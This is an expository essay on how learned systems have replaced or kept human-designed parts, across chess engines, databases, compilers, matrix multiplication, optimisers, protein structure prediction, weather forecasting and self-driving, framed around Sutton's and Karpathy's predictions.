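Stockfish complicates Sutton's prediction that human-designed structure will lose its value as computation grows. It has been trained on ever more data, but an engine has limited time for each move, and a slower evaluation leaves less of that time for search. A feature that saves computation during play can therefore remain useful however much computation was available for training.

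Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, combines a learned evaluation with a search that has stayed hand-built throughout. It uses alpha-beta search, which stops examining a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already found. Programmers keep adding heuristics to the search. Version 18, for example, uses patterns found during the search to adjust the network's evaluations as a game goes on, a technique that Stockfish's developers call correction history. Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero, which has a larger network and a search descended from AlphaZero's, in most of the major engine finals described in the notes for Stockfish 16.

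### Indexes, compilers and query optimisers

Databases offered an early test of Karpathy's prediction outside games. A database index finds a record from a key, such as an order number, and the usual index is a B-tree, a branching structure that narrows the range of possible locations at each step. Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, pointed out that a B-tree on sorted data is a model that predicts a position from a key. If N is the number of records and F(k) is the fraction of keys no greater than k, then

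position ≈ N · F(k)

and a program can learn F. When order numbers run without gaps from 1,000 upwards, the position is just the key minus a constant, and a tree is unnecessary.

Real data are less regular, so the learned index also records its largest errors in each direction and searches the range they define around the predicted position. Binary search, which halves the range at every step, needs about 27 steps for 100 million records but ten for a range of 1,000. Kraska and colleagues reported lookups up to 70% faster than a well-tuned B-tree, with about a tenth of the memory. Their hybrid design replaced any model whose error was too large with a B-tree, which limited the worst-case lookup time.

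Later designs kept the idea and often dropped the neural network. The PGM-index of Ferragina and Vinciguerra (2020) covers the data with straight-line segments and guarantees that no prediction is off by more than a chosen number of positions. A conventional geometric algorithm fits the lines. Humans contributed a new data structure and a proof, and the program learns only the shape of the data.

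Adding records is harder than reading them, because a new key shifts the position of every key after it. Learned indexes are therefore better suited to files that never change. Google's Bigtable database stores its data in such files, and *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* (Abu-Libdeh et al., 2020) reports faster reads from Bigtable with a learned index built in. General-purpose databases such as PostgreSQL still use the B-tree by default.

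Machine learning now guides some decisions in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. A compiler often has to decide whether to inline a function, which means copying its body into the place that calls it. Inlining removes the overhead of the call and may allow further simplification, but it can make the program larger. LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, makes this decision with a hand-written cost estimate.

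In *MLGO*, Trofin, Qian and colleagues (2021) replaced that estimate with a small network that reads features chosen by engineers, such as the size of the function and the number of constant arguments. They first trained the network to imitate LLVM's own heuristic, then improved it by reinforcement learning, rewarding reductions in program size. This is a human-data start in which the data come from a hand-written heuristic. The network made programs up to 7% smaller than LLVM's strongest size setting did, and it still worked on the same programs after months of changes to their code.

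The rest of the compiler stayed the same. Hand-written code still checks whether inlining is legal and carries it out, so a bad prediction makes a program larger or slower but not incorrect. In 2022, Google announced that it had used the method for its Fuchsia operating system. In the same announcement, Google also reported that a second network, used to choose which values stay in the processor's fastest memory, let some data-centre programs handle 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second. Gains of this size matter to Google because it spends so much on computing. Most other users get LLVM's hand-written heuristics, because the learned ones are optional and someone has to train, ship and maintain the models.

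A database's query optimiser faces a larger choice. It decides in which order to combine tables and which method to use for each combination, and a bad plan can take many times as long as a good one. Neo, a 2019 system by Ryan Marcus and colleagues, learned to build whole plans itself, starting from plans made by an existing optimiser. Two years later, the same researchers took a more modest approach in *Bao* (2021), which leaves the hand-written optimiser in place and steers it:

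1. For each query, Bao asks the optimiser for several plans. Each time it forbids a different set of methods, such as one way of joining tables.
2. A neural network predicts how long each plan will take.
3. The database runs the plan with the best prediction, and Bao records the actual time.
4. Bao regularly retrains the network on a random resample of these records, which varies its predictions enough to keep it trying alternatives.

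No fixed setting could do Bao's job, because forbidding one method speeds up some queries and badly slows others. Bao needed much less training than Neo. It chooses only among plans that the old optimiser produced, so the results are always correct, but it can't find a plan outside that set.

Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* that Microsoft enabled this kind of steering by default in SCOPE, its internal data-processing system. Most of their engineering went into keeping the changes manageable for the people who run the system, keeping exploration within a budget, and preventing queries from suddenly becoming slower. They moved the learning to a separate offline process so that they could test a change before customers' jobs depended on it.

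Independent results are less favourable to fully replacing conventional query optimisers with learned ones. *Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?* (Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger, 2024) compared several learned optimisers under the same conditions and found that PostgreSQL's conventional optimiser was often competitive or better. The choice of training and test queries made a large difference. A learned optimiser that does well on queries resembling its training examples may do badly on new ones, and it may make an important query much slower even if it improves average performance.

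### Sorting routines and matrix multiplication

In the systems above, a network makes decisions while the software runs. A learner can also search for an algorithm in advance and output it as ordinary code, which people can inspect and run without the network.

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepMind's AlphaDev, which adapted AlphaZero to a game in which each move adds one machine instruction to a program. The reward depended on whether the program sorted its test inputs and how fast it ran. For sorting three numbers, AlphaDev found a program with 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the human benchmark. It removed an instruction by computing min(A, B) instead of min(A, B, C), which gives the same answer because an earlier step had already ensured that B ≤ C.

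Routines for sorting three to five numbers matter because programs that sort long lists break them into short pieces. DeepMind reported that its changes to LLVM's standard C++ library made sorting up to 70% faster for very short lists but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The overall method for sorting long lists is still the one people designed. The trick is now readable code too, in a library helper function that sorts three values assuming two are already in order.

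*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) soon presented a routine for sorting three numbers that is shorter and faster than AlphaDev's. AlphaDev had started without human sorting programs and found an improvement that the library's maintainers had missed for years, but its answer was not the global optimum, even for a problem this small.

Matrix multiplication has a longer history of discoveries by people and machines. The schoolbook method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven. The entries can themselves be matrices, so his method can be used repeatedly to multiply larger ones. Using it twice reduces the number of multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices from 64 to 49.

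Finding such a method amounts to writing a three-dimensional table of numbers T, which encodes matrix multiplication, as a sum

T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + u₂⊗v₂⊗w₂ + … + uᵣ⊗vᵣ⊗wᵣ

where each term represents one multiplication, so a smaller r means a faster method. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) made this a single-player game in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. Their program, AlphaTensor, subtracts one term per move and tries to reach zero in as few moves as possible. It found a method with 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, but only for arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In the same arithmetic, it reduced the record for 5 × 5 matrices from 98 to 96.

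Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer (2022) announced a method with 95. They later described a general technique based on "flips". If two terms share a factor a, then

a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b′⊗c′ = a⊗(b + b′)⊗c + a⊗b′⊗(c′ − c)

which changes the method without changing the result or the number of terms. After many random flips, two terms sometimes merge or one becomes zero, which saves a multiplication. Moosbauer and Poole (2025), in *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, combined flips with symmetries and reached 93 multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices in ordinary arithmetic. Their search uses no neural network. It relies on people's insight into which changes are safe and which symmetries to impose, along with a great deal of computation.

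AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, works on programs instead of tables. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions are changed further. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that the system improved 14 matrix multiplication records. The best-known result multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than two rounds of Strassen's method. People supplied a numerical search program, AlphaEvolve improved it, and the improved program found the 48-multiplication method.

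Earlier methods had already used fewer multiplications than Strassen's in restricted settings, although press coverage often described AlphaEvolve's as the first improvement in 56 years. AlphaTensor had reached 47 in arithmetic modulo 2, and a 1970 method by Abraham Waksman needs only 46 for ordinary numbers. Waksman's method cannot be applied repeatedly, as Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's can, because it assumes that a × b equals b × a, which is not generally true when a and b are matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) then extended AlphaEvolve's result to more kinds of arithmetic by finding a version with 48 multiplications that does not need complex numbers.

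In this field, programs and people have taken turns improving each other's methods. Relying on the machine results carries little risk, because anyone can check a proposed method by multiplying out the terms.

### A new rule for Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve also found a rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A job needs both processor time and memory. If a machine runs out of one, whatever remains of the other is stranded, because no new job can use it. Borg already had a hand-written function for ranking the machines that could take a job, and AlphaEvolve started from it. Let c be the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m the same ratio for memory. The new function gives each machine the score

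−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and the highest score is best.

The last two terms add up to 2 when c = m and to more when c and m differ, so the rule gives higher scores to machines where the job would take similar fractions of the free processors and the free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 8 free processors and 32 GB of free memory scores −2.5, since both ratios are 0.25. A machine with 4 free processors and 64 GB scores about −4.9. The job would leave the second machine with half of its free processors but seven eighths of its free memory, and some of that memory might go unused because too few processors are left. The first two terms give higher scores to machines with more free processors and memory.

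Novikov and colleagues tested this rule in a simulator on past workloads before deploying it. They report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The figure is Google's own, and outsiders cannot check it without access to its data centres.

The researchers preferred this function to one found by deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and because engineers could understand it, debug it and predict its behavior. An automatic search replaced the human-designed rule, but the result is still a heuristic that an engineer could have written, or Software 1.0 in Karpathy's terms.

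A readable rule can still be too narrow. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested rules that language models had evolved for bin packing, the related problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible. Most of these rules generalised worse than simple human-designed rules across a wide range of problems. A search that scores rules on one kind of workload will find rules that suit that workload. This does no harm in Google's data centres as long as future jobs resemble past ones, but it makes the formula unlikely to be a good general rule for scheduling.

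### Learning rules and optimisers

Even programs that learn without human examples usually learn by a method that people designed. For example, AlphaGo Zero's researchers designed its loss function. Sutton advises building in only methods of discovery, which leaves open whether a machine could discover those methods too.

In an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, a hand-written formula determines how the agent changes its policy and value estimates after each experience. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) replaced much of this formula with a second network, the meta-network, which takes the agent's experience as input and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. The agent also makes predictions that have no assigned meaning, and training the meta-network determines what they are used for. Many agents learned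 in parallel in different games, and the researchers adjusted the meta-network to improve their scores.

The rule discovered on 57 Atari games outperformed the hand-designed algorithms in the comparison, including MuZero, on those games. More importantly, it worked on games not used to discover it. It outperformed published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and would have come third in the 2021 NetHack competition, which hand-written bots won. This suggests that the rule is a general learning method, although the meta-network that encodes it is much harder to read than a formula.

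Oh and colleagues found that the discovered rule uses bootstrapping, in which an agent updates its present predictions partly from its later ones. Sutton helped develop this idea in the 1980s, and TD-Gammon relied on it. The meta-network could have ignored the later predictions but learned to use them, which supports the rediscovery view. The unassigned predictions also seemed to carry information that standard value estimates lack, such as signs of important events shortly before they happened.

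The researchers still supplied a good deal of human knowledge, but they put it into the procedure that searches for rules rather than the rule itself. They decided that the agent would have a policy, an action-value estimate and extra predictions, and that it would learn by moving these towards targets. They also used a conventional reinforcement learning method to judge which changes to the meta-network helped.

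Optimisers, the rules that turn a network's errors into changes in its weights, have proved harder to replace. The usual choice for a decade has been Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014. Let g be the gradient, which shows how the error changes with a weight. Adam keeps a running average m of g and a running average v of g², and then changes the weight by

−η · m / (√v + ε)

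where η sets the size of the step and ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives weights with large and small gradients steps of similar size.

VeLO (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) replaces the optimiser's hand-designed update formula with a network. Training it took about 4,000 months of computation on Google's specialised chips, and it was meant to work on new tasks without tuning. Rezk and colleagues (2023) tested it independently in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* and found that it did need tuning and was not reliably better or faster than hand-designed optimisers.

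A search for readable formulas had more success. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, mutated short programs, starting from AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The researchers simplified the winning program into Lion, which changes each weight by −η times the sign of a running average of the gradient. Like the Borg rule, Lion is shorter than the human formula the search started from. It needs no v, so it uses less memory than Adam.

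However, people designed the main recent challenger to Adam, Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of as separate numbers. Any matrix of running averages can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of its different directions, and Muon uses UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that Muon needed only about half of AdamW's computation to reach the same result. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), an independent comparison that tuned each optimiser carefully, found smaller savings, with training about 1.4 times as fast for small models and only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

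The network that replaced Stockfish's hand-written evaluation also gets its weights from an optimiser that people designed. In August 2026, its training switched to AdamW, mainly to save computation (tony, 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620*).

### Code written by language models

Language models now write a large share of new code. Karpathy treats these models as a third kind of software, controlled by instructions in ordinary language. Their use changes who writes code more than it changes the code itself. A language model asked for a web page or a database usually produces Python, JavaScript or SQL, calls libraries that people wrote, and follows their conventions for names and tests. Human code made up much of its training data, and human programmers often have to review the result.

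Using language models to write code may make human conventions last longer. Trencseni expects programmers to drift towards the languages and designs that the models handle well, which are likely to be those with the most existing code to learn from. A new programming language would then have to overcome both programmers' habits and a shortage of examples for the models. In 2017, Karpathy predicted that programmers would curate data while neural networks did the computing. Many programmers instead use a network to write the kind of program he expected networks to replace.

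## Speech, vision, proteins, weather and driving

In "Software 2.0", Karpathy named image and speech recognition among the fields where learned networks had already replaced hand-written code, and Sutton later used the same two fields as examples in *The Bitter Lesson*. A program cannot learn to recognise photographs by playing against itself, so people have to supply the data. They also have to supply the data for predicting proteins and weather, while cars can practise in simulators that people build. Learning has removed some human-designed parts in each of these fields, but all of them still use some human knowledge.

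### Images and speech

In the 2000s, most image-recognition programs computed features that people had designed and passed them to a learned classifier, which named the object. One popular feature was SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999. It divides the area around a point into a 4 × 4 grid and measures how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions within each cell, which gives 128 numbers. HOG, which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published in 2005 for detecting pedestrians, applies a similar measure across a whole image window. Both rely on the idea that edges reveal an object's shape even when the lighting changes.

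AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, learned its features from over a million labelled photographs. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, its top five predictions omitted the correct label for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features.

Leading systems soon dropped hand-designed features, but learning brought back something very similar. Many of the filters in AlexNet's first layer respond to a boundary between light and dark at a particular angle. They resemble Gabor filters, which engineers had long used to detect edges and textures:

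g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) · cos(2πx/λ)

The cosine produces stripes a distance λ apart, the exponential makes them fade with distance from the centre, and rotating the pattern gives filters for other angles. In 2014, Jason Yosinski and colleagues noted that such filters appear in the first layer of nearly every network trained on natural images, whatever its task. This supports the rediscovery view, but only for the simplest features. AlexNet's advantage came from many further layers of features that nobody had designed by hand.

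People still supplied the labels and the convolutional structure, which Brooks counted as built-in knowledge. The Vision Transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020, removed most of that structure. It cuts an image into small squares and learns how they relate to one another. With about 1.3 million training images, it did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks, but with 300 million it did better. Sutton's argument predicts such a crossover. But the larger data set also consisted of labelled photographs, so with less human-designed structure, the network needed far more human-supplied data.

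Older speech recognisers contained even more explicit knowledge. They modelled phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and used a hand-written dictionary to combine them into words. Deep Speech, which Baidu introduced in 2014, dropped both and learned to turn sound directly into letters. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, learned from 680,000 hours of audio with matching transcripts.

Whisper still does not receive raw sound. A fixed program first converts the sound into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy each frequency band contains at each moment. The bands follow the mel scale, which researchers based on how people judge pitch. A common formula for it is

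m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700)

where f is the frequency in hertz. The step from 100 to 200 hertz covers nearly seven times as much of this scale as the step from 5,000 to 5,100, so the spectrogram gives more detail at low frequencies. In 2015, Tara Sainath and colleagues at Google trained a network on raw sound and matched the accuracy of a similar network that used mel features. Its learned filters were also concentrated at low frequencies. The spectrogram is therefore replaceable, but it is cheap to compute and a network that has to learn its own filters may end up with similar ones.

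### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did this far more accurately than its rivals in CASP14, a blind test held in 2020. It learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment, and its design contained a good deal of biology and geometry:

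- Evolutionary alignments. The program finds related proteins and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one requires a matching change in the other.
- Triangular updates. The network stores information about every pair of amino acids. The distances between any three of them must satisfy d(i, j) ≤ d(i, k) + d(k, j), so the network updates what it holds about i and j by considering every third amino acid k.
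- Frames and torsion angles. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and describes the side chains by their angles of rotation.
- Chemical penalties. Training penalises impossible bond lengths and overlapping atoms.

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced its successor, which also predicts the structures of DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Frames and torsion angles for amino acids do not describe these molecules. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains that AlphaFold 3 therefore removes the frames and angles, along with the chemical penalties, and works directly with atomic coordinates. During training, the program adds random noise to the atoms' positions,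 and a network learns to remove it. To predict a structure, the program starts from random positions and refines them step by step.

A review of the field, *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, says that the part of AlphaFold 3 that builds the structure drops "almost everything that was believed to make AlphaFold2 successful". The rest of AlphaFold 3 changed less, keeping the information about pairs and the triangular updates. It also still uses alignments, but *Analysing protein complexes in plant science* reports that only four blocks of the network process them.

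AlphaFold 3 moved one piece of geometric knowledge from the architecture into the training data. AlphaFold 2's structure module was designed so that its predictions did not depend on how a protein was turned in space. AlphaFold 3 has no such guarantee, so its developers rotated the training examples at random, much as AlphaGo Zero's designers had used rotated boards. Other chemistry became less reliable. Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts the mirror image of a molecule, which matters because mirror-image drugs can have different effects.

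AlphaFold 3 became more accurate as well as more general. According to *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction*, it is considerably better than traditional docking tools at predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, and considerably better than a specialised version of AlphaFold 2 at predicting how proteins bind to each other. On a standard docking test, Abramson and colleagues found that it placed about 76% of the molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position, compared with about 52% for Vina, a widely used docking tool. However, the developers changed the training data and much of the architecture at the same time, so these gains do not show that removing the hand-designed geometry improved accuracy.

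ESMFold, which Meta introduced in 2022, replaces the alignments with a language model trained on millions of protein sequences. Such a model can learn which positions change together without looking up related proteins for each prediction. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, ESMFold averaged about 0.83 on one set of recently determined structures, compared with 0.88 for AlphaFold 2. On the harder proteins in CASP14, the scores were about 0.68 and 0.85, so alignments still helped considerably where prediction was difficult.

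*SimpleFold* (2025) goes further. It drops the pair information and triangular updates too, and uses general-purpose transformer blocks.

| Human-designed part | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 | SimpleFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary alignments | Central | Smaller role | Replaced by a protein language model |
| Pair information and triangular updates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amino-acid frames and torsion angles | Yes | No | No |
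| Chemical penalty terms | Yes | No | No |

SimpleFold's largest version, with three billion parameters, is competitive on standard tests but does not generally match AlphaFold 2. On the CASP14 proteins, it does better than ESMFold and worse than AlphaFold 2. Its developers expect such networks to learn the symmetries of proteins from data as they are scaled further, which is Sutton's prediction applied to biology.

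But SimpleFold was trained mostly on structures predicted by earlier networks, about nine million of them, in addition to experimental ones. Those earlier networks included AlphaFold 2, which uses alignments and triangular updates. Stockfish's first neural network similarly learned from the hand-written formula that it later replaced. SimpleFold therefore shows that a network can make good predictions without the hand-designed parts, but not that it could have learned to do so without training on predictions from networks that had them.

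### Weather

In conventional weather forecasting, a computer solves equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture step by step on a grid covering the planet. Scientists write and tune approximate formulas by hand for clouds and other processes too small for the grid. The usual way to improve these models is to use a finer grid, but *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) notes that halving the spacing between grid points takes roughly eight times as much computation.

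GraphCast, which DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses none of these equations. Its network takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. Repeating this step 40 times gives a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Remi Lam and colleagues compared it with the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), usually considered the best of its kind. GraphCast was more accurate on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast length.

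ECMWF then built its own learned system, AIFS, and began running it operationally on 25 February 2025 alongside its physics-based model, the IFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS beats the IFS for the vast majority of variables and forecast lengths. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) reports that AIFS is about 1,000 times as energy-efficient as conventional systems. A newer version also forecasts ocean waves. According to *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026), its errors in wave height are about 10% smaller than those of ECMWF's operational wave model, a gain of roughly one day of useful forecast.

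#### The physics in the training data

Weather stations and satellites do not measure every variable everywhere, so a network needs a more complete record of past weather. GraphCast and AIFS both learned from ERA5, a reanalysis. To produce one, a physics-based model makes a short forecast, and a program corrects it with the observations that have since arrived. In the simplest case, with one forecast f and one observation o of the same temperature, the corrected value x minimises

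(x − f)²/σf² + (x − o)²/σo²

where σf² and σo² are the typical squared errors of the forecast and the observation. If the forecast is 10°C, the observation is 12°C, and σf² and σo² are 1 and 3, the reanalysis records 10.5°C. Where there is no observation, it relies on the physics-based model and on nearby measurements.

According to *MAUSAM* (2025), AIFS trained on ERA5 data for 1979–2018 and then on the analyses ECMWF makes for its daily forecasts. It also needs such an analysis for each forecast it makes. The original paper, *AIFS* (2024), explains that learned systems take their starting conditions from operational physics-based forecasting systems. The forecasting step therefore no longer uses human knowledge of physics, but the training data and starting conditions still depend on it.

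A network that learns from a physics-based model can still outperform it. The ERA5 record for next Friday will include observations made on Friday, which a physics-based forecast issued today cannot use. A network trained on such records can learn to correct errors that the physics-based forecast would make in the days between.

#### Rare and extreme weather

The training objective causes some of the weaknesses of learned forecasts. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 40 metres per second to one of two towns, with equal probability, and none to the other. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 20 metres per second for both towns, although neither will have winds of that speed. Training on squared error therefore tends to produce blurred forecasts with storms that are too weak.

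An ensemble is a set of forecasts that represents the possible outcomes. ECMWF's learned ensemble, which has 51 members, became operational in July 2025. Its developers trained it with a version of the continuous ranked probability score,

E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent forecasts from the ensemble, y is the actual outcome, and a lower score is better. In the example, predicting 20 for a town always gives a score of 20. An ensemble whose members predict 40 and 0 equally often scores 20 − 10 = 10. This objective rewards an ensemble for including both realistic outcomes, while squared error rewards the unrealistic average.

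A better objective does not solve the problem of forecasting events that are missing from a network's training data. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), compared GraphCast and other learned systems with ECMWF's physics-based forecast. The physics-based forecast was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and the learned systems tended to underestimate how far a record would be broken. In a more controlled test, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones from a network's training data, and the network then failed to forecast the strongest ones. When they removed these storms from only one ocean region, the network could still forecast them there to some extent, so it had learned something general from storms elsewhere.

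These results fit the relocation view. The equations of motion apply to storms of any strength, while what a network learns about storms depends on its training examples. Researchers can't add to those examples by generating more real weather, the way AlphaGo Zero could generate more games.

#### Hybrids and forecasts without physics

NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google published in 2024, keeps the equations for large-scale motion and replaces the hand-tuned formulas for clouds and other small processes with a neural network. The researchers trained the network through the equations, so it learned corrections that improved the whole forecast. Its forecasts over several days are competitive with those of leading learned and physics-based models, and it can simulate decades of climate. However, its developers report that it does not extrapolate to substantially different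 future climates, so keeping part of the physics did not make the learned part reliable under new conditions.

Other researchers are trying to remove the physics-based model altogether. ECMWF's GraphDOP learns directly from satellite measurements and other observations. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) explains that it needs neither a reanalysis nor a physics-based starting point, and can predict what an instrument would measure in places that have none. The motivation, according to *DAWP* (2025), is that systems that depend on reanalysis inherit its delays, its limited use of observations and its reliance on a physics-based model.

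*Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* points out that observations are sparse and vary in quality, and that it is hard to capture the full state of the Earth without a physics-based model. Without one, a forecasting centre would also become more vulnerable to a failed satellite or a change in calibration. Forecasting this way removes human knowledge of how air moves, but it still needs knowledge of how to build and calibrate instruments.

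So far, forecasting centres have added learned systems without switching off the old ones. *Beyond Resolution* describes the IFS as still the operational backbone of European forecasts for the days ahead. In December 2025, the US weather agency NOAA began running learned global models, one of them developed from GraphCast. NOAA combines learned and physics-based forecasts in one of its ensembles.

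### Driving with and without written rules

In 2023, Elon Musk demonstrated version 12 of Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving. InsideEVs quotes his claim that version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ and that version 12 had "basically none of that". Version 11 had explicit code for roundabouts, for example. Tesla describes the replacement as a single network trained on millions of video clips, according to Chen's *Tesla’s New FSD Beta Is a Make-or-Break Bet on AI*. The figure for deleted code is Tesla's own, and outsiders cannot inspect the software.

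The clips contain human habits as well as human skill. During the demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign but didn't fully stop. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the software team, said that Tesla's data showed only 0.5% of people fully stop at such signs. A programmer would probably have written the rule from the traffic code, whereas a network that learns from drivers may pick up what they actually do. Tesla had removed written driving rules, but the car's behaviour still depended on how people drive and which clips Tesla chose for training.

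Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also relies on large learned models but divides the work among several parts. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large teacher model that trains a smaller student to drive the car. A separate onboard system checks every path the student proposes. Waymo (2026) calls this arrangement non-negotiable for operating safely at scale, because when a single network turns camera images into steering commands, engineers cannot easily tell why it made a mistake.

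Waymo has kept a human decision about which part of its system may overrule another, though the checking system uses AI rather than the old style of hand-written driving code. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company's cars have driven over 200 million miles without a driver. That record shows that the design works in practice, but not that a single network would do worse. Waymo also has a commercial interest in arguing that newer rivals cannot catch up quickly.

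#### Gigaflow's self-play

Both companies use recordings of human driving. At Apple, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving system without any, as described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. In their simulator, Gigaflow, copies of one small network control up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians on a shared map. In under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors, the copies covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving.

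The researchers tested the result on three established benchmarks without further training.

| Benchmark | Best earlier result | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 83 | 92 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 94 | 99 |
| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | 94.3 | 99.2 |

The earlier CARLA results came from hand-designed drivers, so self-play beat explicit human rules on that benchmark. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues defined the combined Waymax score themselves, but Gigaflow also did better on its components. Gigaflow collided in 0.43% of scenarios, compared with 4.59% for the best of the earlier learned drivers. The team examined all 187 collisions and judged that Gigaflow could have avoided only five.

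nuPlan and Waymax start from recorded traffic, but the other cars do not behave entirely like people. In these tests, their acceleration follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that traffic researchers published in 2000:

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, s the distance to the car in front, s* a safe distance, and a the maximum acceleration. The car speeds up on an open road and brakes when it gets too close to the car in front. Gigaflow's results therefore show that it can drive among cars that follow a human-designed heuristic, which is weaker evidence that it can drive among human drivers.

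A further test measured how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded human traffic.

| Source of behaviour | Overall realism | Realism of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Best imitation system listed | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Gigaflow | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Vehicles and people that never move | 0.50 | 0.04 |

Gigaflow scores higher overall for resemblance to human driving than several systems that learned from human recordings. But much of the score depends on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, so even traffic that never moves scores 0.50. Gigaflow does very well on both, which accounts for much of its score, but it chooses speeds less like a human than most imitation systems do.

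#### Human choices in the simulator

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic and write that they did not "design delicate reward terms". The reward has nine terms:

R = goal + collision + off-road + comfort + lane + velocity + reverse + stop-line + timestep

Several of the reward terms reflected people's idea of good driving. The agent earned rewards for reaching its destination and keeping to its lane, and penalties for harsh acceleration, reversing, and crossing a line at a red light. The researchers also gave it a map and precomputed routes. They varied the weight of most terms between drivers so the simulation included both cautious and reckless ones. Some drivers occasionally failed to see other cars, and others braked without warning.

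The length of red lights shows how much such choices can matter. The agents value a future reward 0.1% less for each simulated step of 0.3 seconds before it arrives. Suppose that a goal worth 1 lies just beyond a red light. Waiting ten seconds reduces its value by about 0.03, and waiting a minute reduces it by about 0.18. If the penalty for running the light is 0.1, the driver does better to wait at a ten-second light but to run a one-minute light. The designers therefore limited red lights to ten seconds during training, and they report that the trained driver also waits at longer ones.

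*TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow for using only synthetic maps and giving all its agents the same dynamics. The second criticism is only partly fair, because Gigaflow used one model of motion for everything from pedestrians to trucks but varied each vehicle's size, acceleration and steering response.

### Which traffic rules emerge

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), a more recent attempt to reproduce Gigaflow, separates the rules self-play discovers from those people have to supply. The researchers trained two networks on a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use such a system on real roads. Their transformer scored between 17 and 29 on the three sets of CARLA routes, while Gigaflow scored over 90. The networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the transformer had only 57 years of simulated experience.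 It also had not trained on CARLA's maps, so the results do not show which difference caused the gap.

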